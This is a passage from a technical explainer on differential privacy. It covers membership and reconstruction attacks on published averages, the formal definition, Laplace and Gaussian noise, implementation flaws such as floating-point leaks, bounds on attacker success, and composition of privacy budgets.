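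An attacker who sets the threshold halfway, at 12.5, is wrong about 0.6% of outsiders and 0.6% of participants. That is good enough for checking one person, but running the test on a million people to find the 1,000 participants would produce about 6,200 false matches. Raising the threshold to 20 would cut these to about 30 and still catch about 840 of the participants.

Suppose the curator adds random error to each average, with a typical size equal to the sampling error. This doubles the variance of each term, so the standard deviation of *S* rises from 5 to about 7.1. The participants' mean is still 25, so the distance falls only from 5 standard deviations to about 3.5. Errors of about this size stop the efficient reconstruction attacks of the previous section.

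Much larger errors help the curator only if there are not too many traits. If the errors have a typical size *σ* well above the sampling error, the distance is about √*d*/(*n**σ*). If *σ* = 0.3, a trait shared by 50% of participants might appear in the table as 35% or 65%. The distance is then only about 0.5 standard deviations with 25,000 traits, but it rises to 3.3 with a million, even though the published figures are too inaccurate for most uses.

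### Why accurate averages always leak

Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013) proved in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* that no way of distorting averages, whether independent random error or a more sophisticated method, prevents membership attacks if the averages are numerous and even roughly accurate. Their proof uses fingerprinting codes, which Dan Boneh and James Shaw invented to trace pirated copies of digital data.

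Suppose a film distributor hides a different string of 0s and 1s in each customer's copy. A group of customers can compare their copies, find the positions where the strings differ, and put either value there in a pirated copy. The marking assumption is that they cannot see or change the mark where all their strings agree. A fingerprinting code is a set of strings and a tracing procedure that let the distributor identify at least one of the pirates from the pirated copy and almost never accuse an innocent customer. Gábor Tardos found codes that are nearly as short as possible, with strings of about *n*² positions for *n* customers.

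In Bun and colleagues' attack, the curator plays the role of the pirates. Each person's record is one of the strings, and each position is a trait. The curator publishes the share of people with a 1 at each position, with an error of up to ⅓, and the attacker rounds each published share to 0 or 1. If everyone has a 1 at some position, the published share is at least ⅔ and rounds to 1. If everyone has a 0, it is at most ⅓ and rounds to 0. The marking assumption allows either value at the other positions, so the rounded shares satisfy it, and the tracing procedure names someone in the dataset.

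If the curator had left that person out, the procedure would almost never have named them. The published answers must therefore depend noticeably on a single person's record, which differential privacy rules out. A later section derives the exact limit that ε sets on such tests. Bun and colleagues also built a code that still works when up to one answer in 75 is completely wrong.

A curator who wants to publish *d* averages with differential privacy, each correct to within a third, therefore needs at least about √*d* people, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million averages, that is on the order of 1,000 people. Without the privacy requirement, a random sample of fewer than 100 people would almost certainly give averages that close to the population's.

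### How much the attacker has to know

One objection is that these attackers know too much to be realistic. Medical records are not Tardos codewords, and the tracing procedure relies on the secret information used to create the code. The averages test also assumes that the attacker knows the exact frequency of every trait in the population.

In practice, an attacker could estimate the frequencies from a reference group of *m* people. This adds an error of about 1/√*m* to each deviation, which has the same effect as noise from the curator. The distance between participants and outsiders falls from √(*d*/*n*) to

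√(*d*/*n*) ÷ √(1 + *n*/*m*).

In the example with 1,000 participants and 25,000 traits, a reference group of 1,000 people reduces the distance from 5 to about 3.5, and a group of 100 reduces it to 1.5. Public collections such as HapMap can provide a reference group, though the group has to match the study's participants in ancestry.

With enough traits, the attacker needs only one reference person. *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2015) describes an attack that compares the target's score with that of one random member of the population. The attacker concludes that the target took part if the target's score is higher by more than √(8*d* ln(1/*δ*)), where *d* is the number of traits and *δ* is the rate of false accusations the attacker will accept.

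If the target did not take part, she and the reference person are both random members of the population, so neither is more likely to score higher. This is true however the curator produced the averages, so the attacker does not need to know the method.

Participants tend to score higher. Suppose all *n* participants have a trait, so that the true average is +1. If the published answer is off by less than ½, it must be above ½. If the participants are then changed to −1 one at a time, the answer must end below −½, so it moves by more than 1 in total, or more than 1/*n* per change on average. The answer must therefore move with the participants' values, whatever method the curator uses. Over *d* traits, this gives some participant an advantage on the order of *d*/*n*, which exceeds the attacker's threshold once *d* is well above *n*². For a study of 100 people and a false accusation rate of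 1%, the attack needs roughly 400,000 traits, fewer than Homer's chip measured. For 1,000 people, it needs tens of millions.

With so little information, the attack is only guaranteed to identify at least one participant. The attack gets stronger with a larger reference group and more accurate answers. If the answers are within *α* of the truth, about 1/*α*² reference people and *α*²*n*² traits are enough to identify on the order of 1/*α*² participants, or about 100 people when *α* is 0.1, again ignoring constants and logarithms. A curator could reach the same accuracy by publishing exact averages for a random 100 participants, which would expose about as many. If the published answers depend only on the true averages, so that no participant counts for more than another, the attacker can identify every participant using on the order of *n*² traits.

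The proof only works if the curator is uncertain about the population. A curator who already knew the population's frequencies could publish those without using the data, and no attack could succeed. Attacks would also fail if the curator knew that each frequency was either 25% or 75%. It could publish whichever was closer to the data, and one person's record would almost never change the choice. Dwork and colleagues therefore assume that the frequencies could lie anywhere in a fairly wide range. That is usually realistic, since curators collect data to find out things they don't know.

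The assumption of independent traits is harder to defend. People tend to inherit neighbouring SNPs together, so 500,000 SNPs provide less evidence than 500,000 independent traits would, and a threshold calculated for independent traits will misidentify too many outsiders as participants. Someone whose ancestry is closer to the study's than to the reference group's can also get a high score without having taken part. Homer and colleagues suggest using SNPs whose frequencies vary little between populations, which reduces the second problem. But correlations can also help attackers. Dwork and colleagues describe how Wang and others used them to attack a study with relatively few SNPs and to reconstruct some participants' DNA.

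## Differential privacy: the definition and the noise that meets it

A membership attack works because each participant pulls a study's averages slightly towards their own values. Differential privacy limits that influence by requiring that a mechanism be about as likely to publish any given result whether or not the dataset includes a particular person's record. A reader can then learn very little from the result about whether that record was there or what it contained.

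The 2006 paper that introduced the definition called it "indistinguishability". *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), the revised version of that paper, credits Michael Schroeder with the name "differential privacy".

### The definition

A mechanism *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets *x* and *x*′ and every set *S* of possible outputs,

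Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ eᵋ × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*].

Neighbouring datasets differ only in the data of one protected unit, which for now is one person. *M*(*x*) is what the mechanism publishes when it runs on *x*, "Pr" means "the probability that", and ∈ means "is in". The number e is about 2.718, and the curator chooses ε (epsilon), which must be zero or larger. The condition requires the probability that the output from *x* falls in *S* to be at most e to the power ε times the probability that the output from *x*′ does. It applies to every pair of neighbouring datasets in both orders, so neither probability can be more than e to the power ε times the other.

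The factor is 1.11 when ε = 0.1, 2.7 when ε = 1, and 148 when ε = 5. The set *S* can be any set of results, such as all those that would lead an insurer to refuse to insure a woman. If the chance of such a result is 2% without her record, then with ε = 0.5 it is at most 3.3% with it.

The probabilities come only from the mechanism's own random choices. Both datasets are fixed, and the attacker may know the full contents of both, but not which one the curator holds. Differential privacy is therefore a property of a mechanism, not of a particular output or dataset. If an insurer publishes a count of 421, nobody can tell from the number whether it is exact or is 417 with noise added. Dwork and Roth describe differential privacy as "a definition, not an algorithm". Many mechanisms meet the definition with the same ε, and some are far more accurate than others.

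A deterministic mechanism cannot meet the definition unless it gives the same output for every dataset. If it gives different outputs for two datasets, then changing one into the other a record at a time must change the output at some step. The output before that step has probability 1 on one dataset and 0 on its neighbour, but the definition requires the two probabilities to be within a finite factor of each other. This rules out exact counts, as well as rounding and suppression by fixed rules.

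Adding noise is not always enough either. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) gives the example of a curator who adds a random error that is always even. However large the errors are, an odd answer then shows that the true count is odd, which is enough for an employer to tell 417 from 418.

The definition limits the ratio of two probabilities, and a limit on their difference would be much weaker. Suppose a curator publishes each record in full with a probability of 1%. One person's presence changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most one percentage point, yet the curator exposes about one person in every hundred. A limit on the ratio forbids this for every ε, because the chance of publishing a person's record is zero when that person is not in the dataset, so it must also be zero when they are.

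### The allowance δ

A common variant tolerates a small amount of that kind of failure. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all the same datasets and sets,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ eᵋ × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The first probability is at most e^ε times the second, plus δ (delta). Researchers call the version without δ "pure" and the version with it "approximate".

The allowance δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the dataset. A mechanism that publishes each record in full with probability δ satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy even with ε = 0. If the dataset has a million people and δ is one in a million, that mechanism exposes one person on average.

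When δ is greater than zero, the condition must hold for sets of outputs, not only for single outputs. Vadhan gives the example of a mechanism that publishes the whole dataset next to a random serial number. If there are enough possible serial numbers, each single output has a probability below δ and meets the condition, but the set of all outputs that contain the dataset does not.

### Who counts as a neighbour

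The privacy guarantee for a given ε depends on which datasets the curator defines as neighbours. One convention lets neighbours differ by adding or removing one person's record, which hides whether that person took part. The other keeps the number of records fixed and replaces one person's record with a different one, which hides the record's contents but treats the size of the dataset as public.

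Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a mechanism with ε = 1 under add-or-remove has an ε of up to 2 under replace-one. For example, if a hospital publishes the number of patients on each ward, adding a patient changes one count by 1, whereas replacing a patient with someone on a different ward changes two counts by 1 each. Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries*, found that Google's function for sums used add-or-remove and IBM's used replace-one, so the same ε gave different guarantees in the two libraries.

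The unit of privacy, meaning whatever the guarantee hides, makes a bigger difference. It can be a person, one event in a person's life, or a whole household. In a location-data example from University of Waterloo course slides (2024), neighbouring datasets may differ in one user's single location, run of consecutive locations, or entire trajectory.

Suppose a clinic publishes statistics with ε = 0.5 and one visit as the unit of privacy. Whether a woman came on a particular Tuesday can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.65. If she came 12 times in the year, the factors for each visit multiply, and all her visits together can change the probability by a factor of up to e⁶, or about 400. For a household of three people with 12 visits each, the limit is e¹⁸, or about 66 million. These are upper limits, and the real leak may be smaller, but the guarantee gives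 her household practically no protection. To guarantee the household a factor of 1.65, the clinic would have to make the household the unit and add more noise.

### Randomised response

The oldest mechanism that meets the definition is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, four decades before the definition, as a way for interviewers to ask about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. In the version that textbooks now use, each person tosses a coin in private. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

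Half the time the first coin makes a person answer truthfully, and in half of the remaining cases the second coin produces the true answer anyway, so the answer is true with probability 3/4. Someone who has used drugs therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who has not says it with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and it is also 3 for "no". Each person's coins are independent of everyone else's, so the ratio stays the same even if the interviewer publishes the full list of answers with names. Thus eᵋ = 3, and ε = ln 3, about 1.1. For other values of ε, each person answers truthfully with probability eᵋ/(eᵋ + 1), which is 62% when ε = 0.5.

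The interviewer can still estimate the true share. If a share *p* of people have used drugs, the expected share of "yes" answers is

¾*p* + ¼(1 − *p*) = ¼ + ½*p*,

so *p* is twice the share of yes answers, minus one half. If 3,100 out of 10,000 people say "yes", the estimate is 2 × 0.31 − 0.5 = 0.12, or 1,200 people.

The coins add error to that estimate. Each answer is "yes" with probability 3/4 or 1/4, and its variance is 3/16 either way. The variances of 10,000 answers add up to 1,875, so the number of yes answers has a standard deviation of about 43. The estimate doubles that number, which doubles the error to about 87 people.

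Suppose the 10,000 people instead tell a curator the truth, and the curator adds one random error to the total before publishing it. As shown below, the curator can achieve the same ε with an error whose standard deviation is about 1.3. With a million people, the error of randomised response grows to about 870, while the curator's stays at 1.3.

In the local model of differential privacy, people add noise to their own data before sharing it. In the central model, a trusted curator collects the raw data and adds noise to the results. The central model is far more accurate, but it leaves a file of true answers that a thief could steal or a court could demand. Randomised response, which follows the local model, leaves no such file. Dwork and colleagues note that browser makers have used the local model to collect usage data.

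In the local model, the interviewer can also reuse the published answers to estimate the share in any subgroup without further weakening anyone's privacy. For a subgroup of 1,000 people, the error would be about 27 people. A trusted curator who answered each of those questions separately would use up some of the privacy budget every time. But the interviewer's method works best for simple questions, and Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* calls it untenable for complex data.

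### Laplace noise

The curator's single error has to be large enough to hide how much one person can change the result. The sensitivity of a computation, Δ, is the most its true result, *f*(*x*), can change between neighbouring datasets. A counting query has a sensitivity of 1, because one person changes a count by at most 1. The sensitivity depends only on the computation and the definition of neighbouring datasets, so the curator can work it out without looking at the data.

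The Laplace mechanism adds noise from a distribution shaped like a tent with curved sides. The probability density of a noise value *y* is

exp(−|*y*|/*b*) ÷ 2*b*,

where exp(*u*) means e to the power *u*, and *b* is the scale, which sets the width of the tent. Moving a distance *b* away from the centre divides the density by e. The standard deviation is about 1.41*b*. The curator sets *b* = Δ/ε, so a smaller ε means wider noise. For a count with ε = 1.1, *b* is 0.91 and the standard deviation is the 1.3 quoted above.

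The proof that this works is short. To publish a number *z*, the curator needs noise of *z* − *f*(*x*) if the dataset is *x* and noise of *z* − *f*(*x*′) if it is *x*′. The ratio of the two densities is

exp((|*z* − *f*(*x*′)| − |*z* − *f*(*x*)|) ÷ *b*).

The expression in the brackets is the distance from *z* to *f*(*x*′) minus the distance from *z* to *f*(*x*). These distances differ by at most the gap between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x*′), which is at most Δ, so the ratio is at most exp(Δ/*b*) = eᵋ. Because this bound holds at every number *z*, it also holds for any set of numbers, as the definition requires.

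The proof does not depend on the size of the dataset, so the error in a count is the same for a village as for a country, and it matters much less for the country.

The insurer's exact answers of 417 and 418 exposed the employee who started work on 3 March. If it instead answers each question with ε = 0.5, the noise in each answer has a scale of 2 and a variance of 8, which is a standard deviation of about 2.8. Variances add, so the difference between the two answers has a variance of 16 and a standard deviation of 4, and the employer is trying to detect a change of only 1. If it guesses that she is ill whenever the difference is more than a half, it will be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

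If the employer repeats its questions to average out the noise, the ε values of the answers add up, as *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains. The two answers here already have a total ε of 1.

### Clipping

Some statistics have no finite sensitivity. If a company publishes its total salary bill, one more employee could in principle add any amount to it, so no finite amount of noise is enough. The usual remedy is clipping (also called clamping), which forces each person's contribution into a fixed range before adding it up. With a limit of $200,000, the curator counts every larger salary as $200,000.

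If each salary is capped at $200,000, the sensitivity of the total is $200,000 under add-or-remove. With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about $283,000. For a company with 1,000 employees, if the headcount is public, the resulting error in the average salary is about $283. A limit of $1 million would raise the error to about $1,400. A limit of $50,000 would cut it to about $71, but the average would be too low because everyone above the limit would count for less than they earn. The curator has to weigh the noise against this bias.

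The curator also has to choose the limit without looking at the raw salaries, or use some of the privacy budget to choose it. If the limit were the highest salary in the company, the size of the noise would depend on one person's pay.

Clipping also limits the influence of people who have many records. A clinic that wants to protect whole patients can count at most five visits from each, so that one patient changes the total by at most 5. If a person contributes a list of numbers, the curator can calculate the list's length (the square root of the sum of the squares) and shrink every number in proportion if the length exceeds a limit. A later section describes how developers use this when they train machine-learning models.

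### Gaussian noise

The Laplace mechanism adds a lot of noise when a curator publishes many numbers and one person can affect all of them. If a curator publishes the number of yes answers to each of 1,000 yes/no survey questions, one more participant can change all 1,000 counts by 1. The sensitivity of a list, for the Laplace mechanism, is the sum of these changes, here 1,000. With ε = 0.5 for the whole survey, every count gets noise with a standard deviation of about 2,800.

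The Gaussian mechanism uses noise from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. When each number in a list gets independent normal noise, the density depends only on the distance from the centre and is the same in every direction. The curator therefore only has to hide the length of the change that one person causes. A list of 1,000 changes of 1 has a length of √1,000, or about 32. A standard formula, valid for ε below 1, sets the standard deviation at

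length × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) ÷ ε.

With ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million, this comes to about 335 for each count, roughly an eighth of the Laplace figure. Vadhan shows that the error per count grows in proportion to the number of counts under pure differential privacy, but only in proportion to its square root if the curator accepts a small δ. For a single count, the normal noise would have a standard deviation of 10.6, against 2.8 for Laplace noise, so the Laplace mechanism is the better choice. At these values of ε and δ, the two standard deviations are equal at about 14 counts.

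Normal noise cannot meet the pure definition for any ε. A bell curve's density shrinks by a larger factor with each step away from its centre, so the ratio between two neighbouring curves grows without limit. For the single count above, the ratio exceeds e^0.5 only when the noise is more than five standard deviations from zero. This happens less than once in ten million draws, and δ allows for those draws.

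Any result that would be impossible without a person's record has a probability of at most δ with it, which is why Vadhan treats δ as a bound on the chance of catastrophic failure. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) warns that people often misinterpret δ. For example, δ is not the probability that the ratio exceeds eᵋ, and randomised response is a counterexample. Suppose the interviewer wants to promise a factor of 2 instead of 3. The probability of a "yes" is ¾ from someone who has used drugs and ¼ from someone who has not. Since ¾ exceeds twice ¼ by ¼, the survey satisfies the definition with ε = ln 2 and δ = ¼. But the ratio exceeds 2 every time someone answers truthfully, which happens ¾ of the time.

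### Later processing and groups

Once a curator has published a differentially private result, nothing that anyone does with it afterwards can weaken the guarantee. Let *g* be any calculation on the output, and let *S* be any set of results that *g* might give. Write *T* for the set of outputs that *g* turns into something in *S*. Then *g*(*M*(*x*)) falls in *S* exactly when *M*(*x*) falls in *T*, so

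Pr[*g*(*M*(*x*)) ∈ *S*] = Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *T*] ≤ eᵋ × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *T*] + δ = eᵋ × Pr[*g*(*M*(*x*′)) ∈ *S*] + δ.

If *g* involves chance, each way its coins could fall gives a fixed calculation for which this holds, so it also holds on average.

The curator can therefore adjust the noisy results before publishing them. For example, if Laplace noise turns a count of 2 into −1.3, the curator can round it up to 0. Attackers can't weaken the guarantee through their own processing either, whether they match the results against a voter list, as Sweeney did to find Governor Weld's records, or wait for better computers. The proof requires *g* to use only the noisy output, not the raw data. A curator who used the true counts to correct the least accurate noisy ones would lose the guarantee.

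The guarantee weakens for groups. If *k* people are removed from a dataset one at a time, each removal changes the probability of a result by a factor of at most eᵋ, so removing all of them changes it by a factor of at most eᵏᵋ. With ε = 0.5, that limit is 1.6 for one person and e², or 7.4, for a family of four. The allowance δ grows faster. Vadhan's bound for a group of *k* people is *k* × eᵏᵋ × δ. With the same ε and δ = one in a million, the bound passes 1 at 22 people and no longer guarantees anything.

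The guarantee has to weaken for groups, because a survey of a thousand cancer patients should give different results from a survey of a thousand healthy teenagers. The same argument shows that ε can be too small. With 1,000 people and ε = 0.0001, replacing everyone in the dataset would change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.2, even if each replacement counts as a removal and an addition. Readers could then learn almost nothing about the people in the survey from the published results.

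### When the software breaks the guarantee

These proofs treat noise as a number with unlimited decimal places. Computers usually store numbers in 64 bits, so they can represent only some values, and the standard recipe for Laplace noise skips many of those. Mironov found that this breaks the privacy guarantee. The recipe takes the logarithm of a random number, which leaves irregular gaps between the possible noise values. Adding a true count of 417 shifts these gaps differently from adding 418, so some answers can come from one count but never from the other. Anyone who sees such an answer can tell from its last few digits which of the two counts is true, whatever the value of ε.

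In Mironov's tests on counts of 0 and 1, with noise scales up to 3, a single noisy answer revealed the true count at least 35% of the time. With a scale of a million, which should give an ε of one in a million, it still did so almost 40% of the time.

Mironov used this to attack PINQ, an early system for differentially private queries. The database held text records, and PINQ would report noisy counts of those that began with given characters. He asked for the count for every possible first character. Each answer ruled out about 40% of the wrong counts, so repeating a query a few times left only the right one. For each prefix that occurred, he then added every possible next character and repeated the process. He recovered all 18,000 or so records in fewer than 1,000 queries, at a total ε below one in a million. The three other general-purpose systems publicly available at the time had the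 same flaw.

Rounding the noise before adding it makes this worse, because two true results that differ by less than the rounding step then have no possible answers in common. Mironov's remedy, the snapping mechanism, adds the noise first and then rounds the answer to a coarse grid that is the same for every dataset. In *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit*, Susag and Hsu (2026) checked the ordinary Laplace mechanism and the snapping mechanism with software that computes the exact probability of every output. For true counts of 0 and 1, the ordinary Laplace mechanism could produce an answer from one count that was impossible from the other. The snapping mechanism satisfied differential privacy in every setting they tried, with an ε slightly above the nominal one, such as 1.06 instead of 1. They used 16-bit numbers to keep the calculation manageable, but they expect the results to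 carry over to longer ones.

Noise drawn from a normal distribution has the same problem. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) demonstrated the attack on the widely used packages NumPy and PyTorch. Another remedy, which *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025) recommends, is to draw noise only from whole numbers. However, *Are We There Yet?* found that some programs take longer to draw larger noise values, so an attacker who times the answer can estimate the noise and subtract it.

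Software can also underestimate sensitivity, and Casacuberta and colleagues found this error for sums in essentially all the libraries they examined. The simplest cause is overflow. A 32-bit counter at its maximum of 4,294,967,295 returns to 0 when the program adds 1, so a person who should change the sum by 1 changes it by more than four billion, and noise scaled for a change of 1 is far too small to hide that person's presence. Rounding errors in long sums have similar effects. In one experiment, the researchers ran a mechanism with a claimed ε of 0.5 on two neighbouring datasets and correctly identified which one it had run on in all but 3 of 20,000 runs. If ε were really 0.5, no test could be right more than about 62% of the time.

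They had built those datasets for the purpose, and an attacker would usually need a system that lets analysts transform the records before summing them. A statistical office that publishes a fixed set of tables faces less immediate danger, but it can no longer rely on the proof. The maintainers of several libraries changed their code in response.

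## How the guarantee limits both attacks, and how repeated releases weaken it

When the software draws its noise correctly, ε puts a ceiling on every membership attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. An attacker reads the published output and either accuses the target of having taken part or does not. Let *S* be the set of outputs that lead to an accusation. The true-positive rate is the probability of an output in *S* when the target's record is in the dataset, and the false-positive rate is the same probability when it is not. The two datasets are neighbours, so the definition of differential privacy already contains the limit:

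true-positive rate ≤ eᵋ × false-positive rate + δ.

An attacker could satisfy this by accusing everybody, which makes both rates 100%. The definition also holds for the outputs outside *S* with the two datasets swapped, and this gives a second limit:

1 − false-positive rate ≤ eᵋ × (1 − true-positive rate) + δ.

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack that mistakes 1% of outsiders for participants correctly identifies at most 2.7% of participants, and one that correctly identifies 99% of participants mistakes at least 97% of outsiders for participants. Conversely, according to *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013), a mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if no test can break either limit.

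The earlier test on exact averages, with 1,000 participants and 25,000 traits, could identify 84% of participants while wrongly flagging about 3 in 100,000 outsiders. The first rate is about 27,000 times the second, or about e^10.2 times, so no mechanism with an ε of 10 or less and a tiny δ allows an attack this accurate.

### What an attacker can come to believe

Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into beliefs. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The attacker's odds that the target took part, after seeing the output, are the earlier odds multiplied by

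Pr[this output if she took part] ÷ Pr[this output if she did not].

With δ = 0, this ratio is at most eᵋ. An attacker who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, and so ends with odds of at most eᵋ to 1, or a probability of at most eᵋ/(1 + eᵋ). This assumes that her taking part would not change what the attacker expects of the other records. The table gives the highest belief an attacker can reach from each of three starting points.

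| ε | Odds grow by a factor of at most | From 50% | From 10% | From 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 69% | 17% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97% |

The 50% column is the one usually quoted, but it does not always describe a realistic attacker. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) gives the example of a dataset in which everyone has a rare disease. An attacker who starts at 50% already thinks the target is far more likely than a stranger to be ill. The largest possible rise in belief also occurs at a different starting point, 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). With ε = 2, an attacker who starts there can go from 27% to 73%, a rise of 46 points, while one who starts at 50% can gain only 38.

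### How many secrets an attacker can recover

The same two limits cap reconstruction. Suppose each person's secret is a fair coin toss, and neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one person's record, so that her secret can change from 0 to 1. Pick one person. Let *a* be the probability that the attacker guesses 1 when her secret is 1, and let *b* be the probability that the attacker guesses 0 when it is 0. The guess is a calculation on the published output, so the guarantee covers it. With δ = 0,

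*a* ≤ eᵋ × (1 − *b*) and *b* ≤ eᵋ × (1 − *a*).

Adding the two gives *a* + *b* ≤ eᵋ × (2 − *a* − *b*). Her secret is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the attacker's chance of being right is the average of *a* and *b*, and rearranging gives

(*a* + *b*)/2 ≤ eᵋ/(1 + eᵋ).

This holds for every person, so it also limits the share of secrets that any attacker can expect to get right. An attacker can expect to get 90% right only if eᵋ is at least 9, so ε must be at least ln 9, or about 2.2. Below that value, a mechanism with δ = 0 cannot be blatantly non-private. A curator who states ε for adding or removing a record has to double it before comparing it with 2.2, so the threshold becomes 1.1.

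Randomised response reaches the formula's limit exactly. With ε = ln 3, an attacker who believes every published answer gets 75% right on average. The curator who publishes half of the records in full lets an attacker who guesses the rest get the same share right, but exposes the people in those records with certainty, while randomised response leaves a one in four chance of error about each person.

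### Records with more than two possible values

Most records contain more than one bit. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, studied an attacker who knows every record except one and also knows how likely each possible value of the missing record is. Let κ (kappa) be the attacker's chance of success with the best guess made before seeing any output. Now imagine that the curator replaces the missing record with a fixed dummy. The output then says nothing about the real record, so the attacker still succeeds with probability at most κ. Putting the real record back can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most eᵋ, and therefore

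chance of reconstruction ≤ κ × eᵋ.

If the secret is a four-digit number on a licence plate, an example from later work by Hayes, there are 10,000 possibilities and κ is 1 in 10,000. The limit is 0.2% at ε = 3 and 30% at ε = 8. For *m* equally likely values, a result that Balle and colleagues cite gives a sharper limit,

eᵋ/(*m* + eᵋ − 1),

which lowers the 30% to 23%. With *m* = 2 it becomes the limit for coin-toss secrets.

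Under this formula, reconstruction can stay hard at an ε that exposes membership. At ε = 8, the output can multiply the attacker's odds by almost 3,000. This is enough to settle a yes-or-no question such as membership, but it raises a one-in-a-billion chance of reconstructing a record to only about three in a million. In experiments by Balle and colleagues, training image classifiers with large values of ε stopped their reconstruction attack, although those values were far too large to prevent membership attacks by an equally well-informed attacker. A social network whose list of members is already public might reasonably choose such a value to protect private photographs.

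The choice is safe only if attackers know no more than the curator assumes. A photograph has thousands of pixels, but an attacker who already has a similar picture of the car needs to recover only the four digits. An attacker who has narrowed a record down to two candidates only has to choose between them, as in a membership test. Balle and colleagues proved that any mechanism resisting exact reconstruction for every such pair of candidates must be differentially private.

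Two mechanisms with the same ε can also differ greatly in how well they resist reconstruction. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, studied DP-SGD, the standard way to train a model with differential privacy, which adds noise at every training step. The attacker had to pick the true record from ten candidates, so a blind guess was right 10% of the time. The researchers trained for 100 steps and set the noise so that ε was always 4, with δ = 10⁻⁵. When each step used about 1% of the data, no attack could succeed more than about 20% of the time, and theirs succeeded 15% of the time. When each step used 99%, the limit was 35% and their attack reached 32%. The general formula for ten candidates gives a limit of 86% at ε = 4, which greatly overstates the risk in both cases.

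### Adding up releases

Most curators publish more than once. If two releases use independent noise, the probability of seeing both outputs is the product of their separate probabilities. The ratio of this probability between neighbouring datasets is then at most e to the power ε₁ times e to the power ε₂, so the ε values add. The δ values add too. Vadhan notes that results of this kind hold even when the analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, as an employer looking for one person's diagnosis would.

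Curators therefore treat ε as a budget. They fix a total and divide it among their releases, and a release with a larger share is more accurate but leaves less for the others. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, calls this division a value judgement about which results matter most. The rule also applies across organisations. If a hospital and an insurer each publish statistics from data that includes the same woman, both with ε = 1, the combined ε for her is at most 2, even if the two don't coordinate. But nobody tracks her total, which grows with every organisation that publishes results from her data.

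Simple addition is often too pessimistic. Suppose a curator adds Laplace noise to *k* answers, and one person's record raises each true answer by 1. The ratio can reach its maximum only if every answer lies above the larger of its two possible true values. If her record is in the data, this requires all *k* noise values to be positive, which has a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ. For 100 answers, that is less than one in 10³⁰. Almost always, some answers are more likely if she took part and others are more likely if she did not, so their effects partly cancel.

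The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two datasets. In pure differential privacy it always lies between −ε and ε, and the losses from separate releases add up. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, proved a result which implies that the average loss per release is at most ε²/2. Over *k* releases, the total drifts upwards by at most *k*ε²/2 and scatters around that by about ε√*k*. A curator who accepts a small δ can ignore the very rare totals far above this. Two of their results combine to give

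total ε = *k*ε²/2 + ε × √(2*k* ln(1/δ)).

As long as *k*ε² is small, the second term dominates and the total grows like the square root of the number of releases. With ε = 0.01 for each release and δ = one in a million, the total is 0.53 for 100 releases and 5.8 for 10,000, so 100 times as many releases raise it by a factor of about 11. Simple addition would give 1 and 100. For a handful of releases, simple addition gives the lower total. Two releases with ε = 0.5 total 1 by addition and 4 by the formula.

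### Zero-concentrated differential privacy

Finding the smallest valid total for many releases with different ε and δ values is computationally intractable in general, so curators need a quantity that is easy to add. Bun and Steinke's is zero-concentrated differential privacy, which refines an idea of Cynthia Dwork and Guy Rothblum. A mechanism satisfies it with parameter ρ (rho) if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every number α greater than 1,

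D_α(*M*(*x*) ‖ *M*(*x*′)) ≤ ρα.

D_α is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A larger α gives more weight to rare outputs with a large privacy loss. In effect, the definition requires large losses to be about as rare as they would be if the loss followed a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ.

Normal noise produces exactly that curve. If one person can change a list of results by a length of at most Δ, and the curator adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to each result, then

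ρ = Δ²/(2σ²).

The means and variances of independent bell curves add, so the ρ values of separate releases add as well. Bun and Steinke prove that they add for every other kind of noise too. For a family of *k* people, Δ can be *k* times as large, so ρ grows by a factor of *k*², or 16 for a family of four. To state the result in the older terms, a curator can pick any δ and use

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

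Using the single number ρ loses some information. *Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes ρ as a straight line drawn above a curve that has a separate value for every α. The line fits the curve almost perfectly for normal noise but can be far too high for other kinds of noise. Converting ρ to ε loses more information. With ρ = 0.5 and δ = one in a million, the conversion formula gives an ε of about 5.8, while Steinke's exact formula for normal noise gives 4.9.

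### Ten thousand answers about ten thousand people

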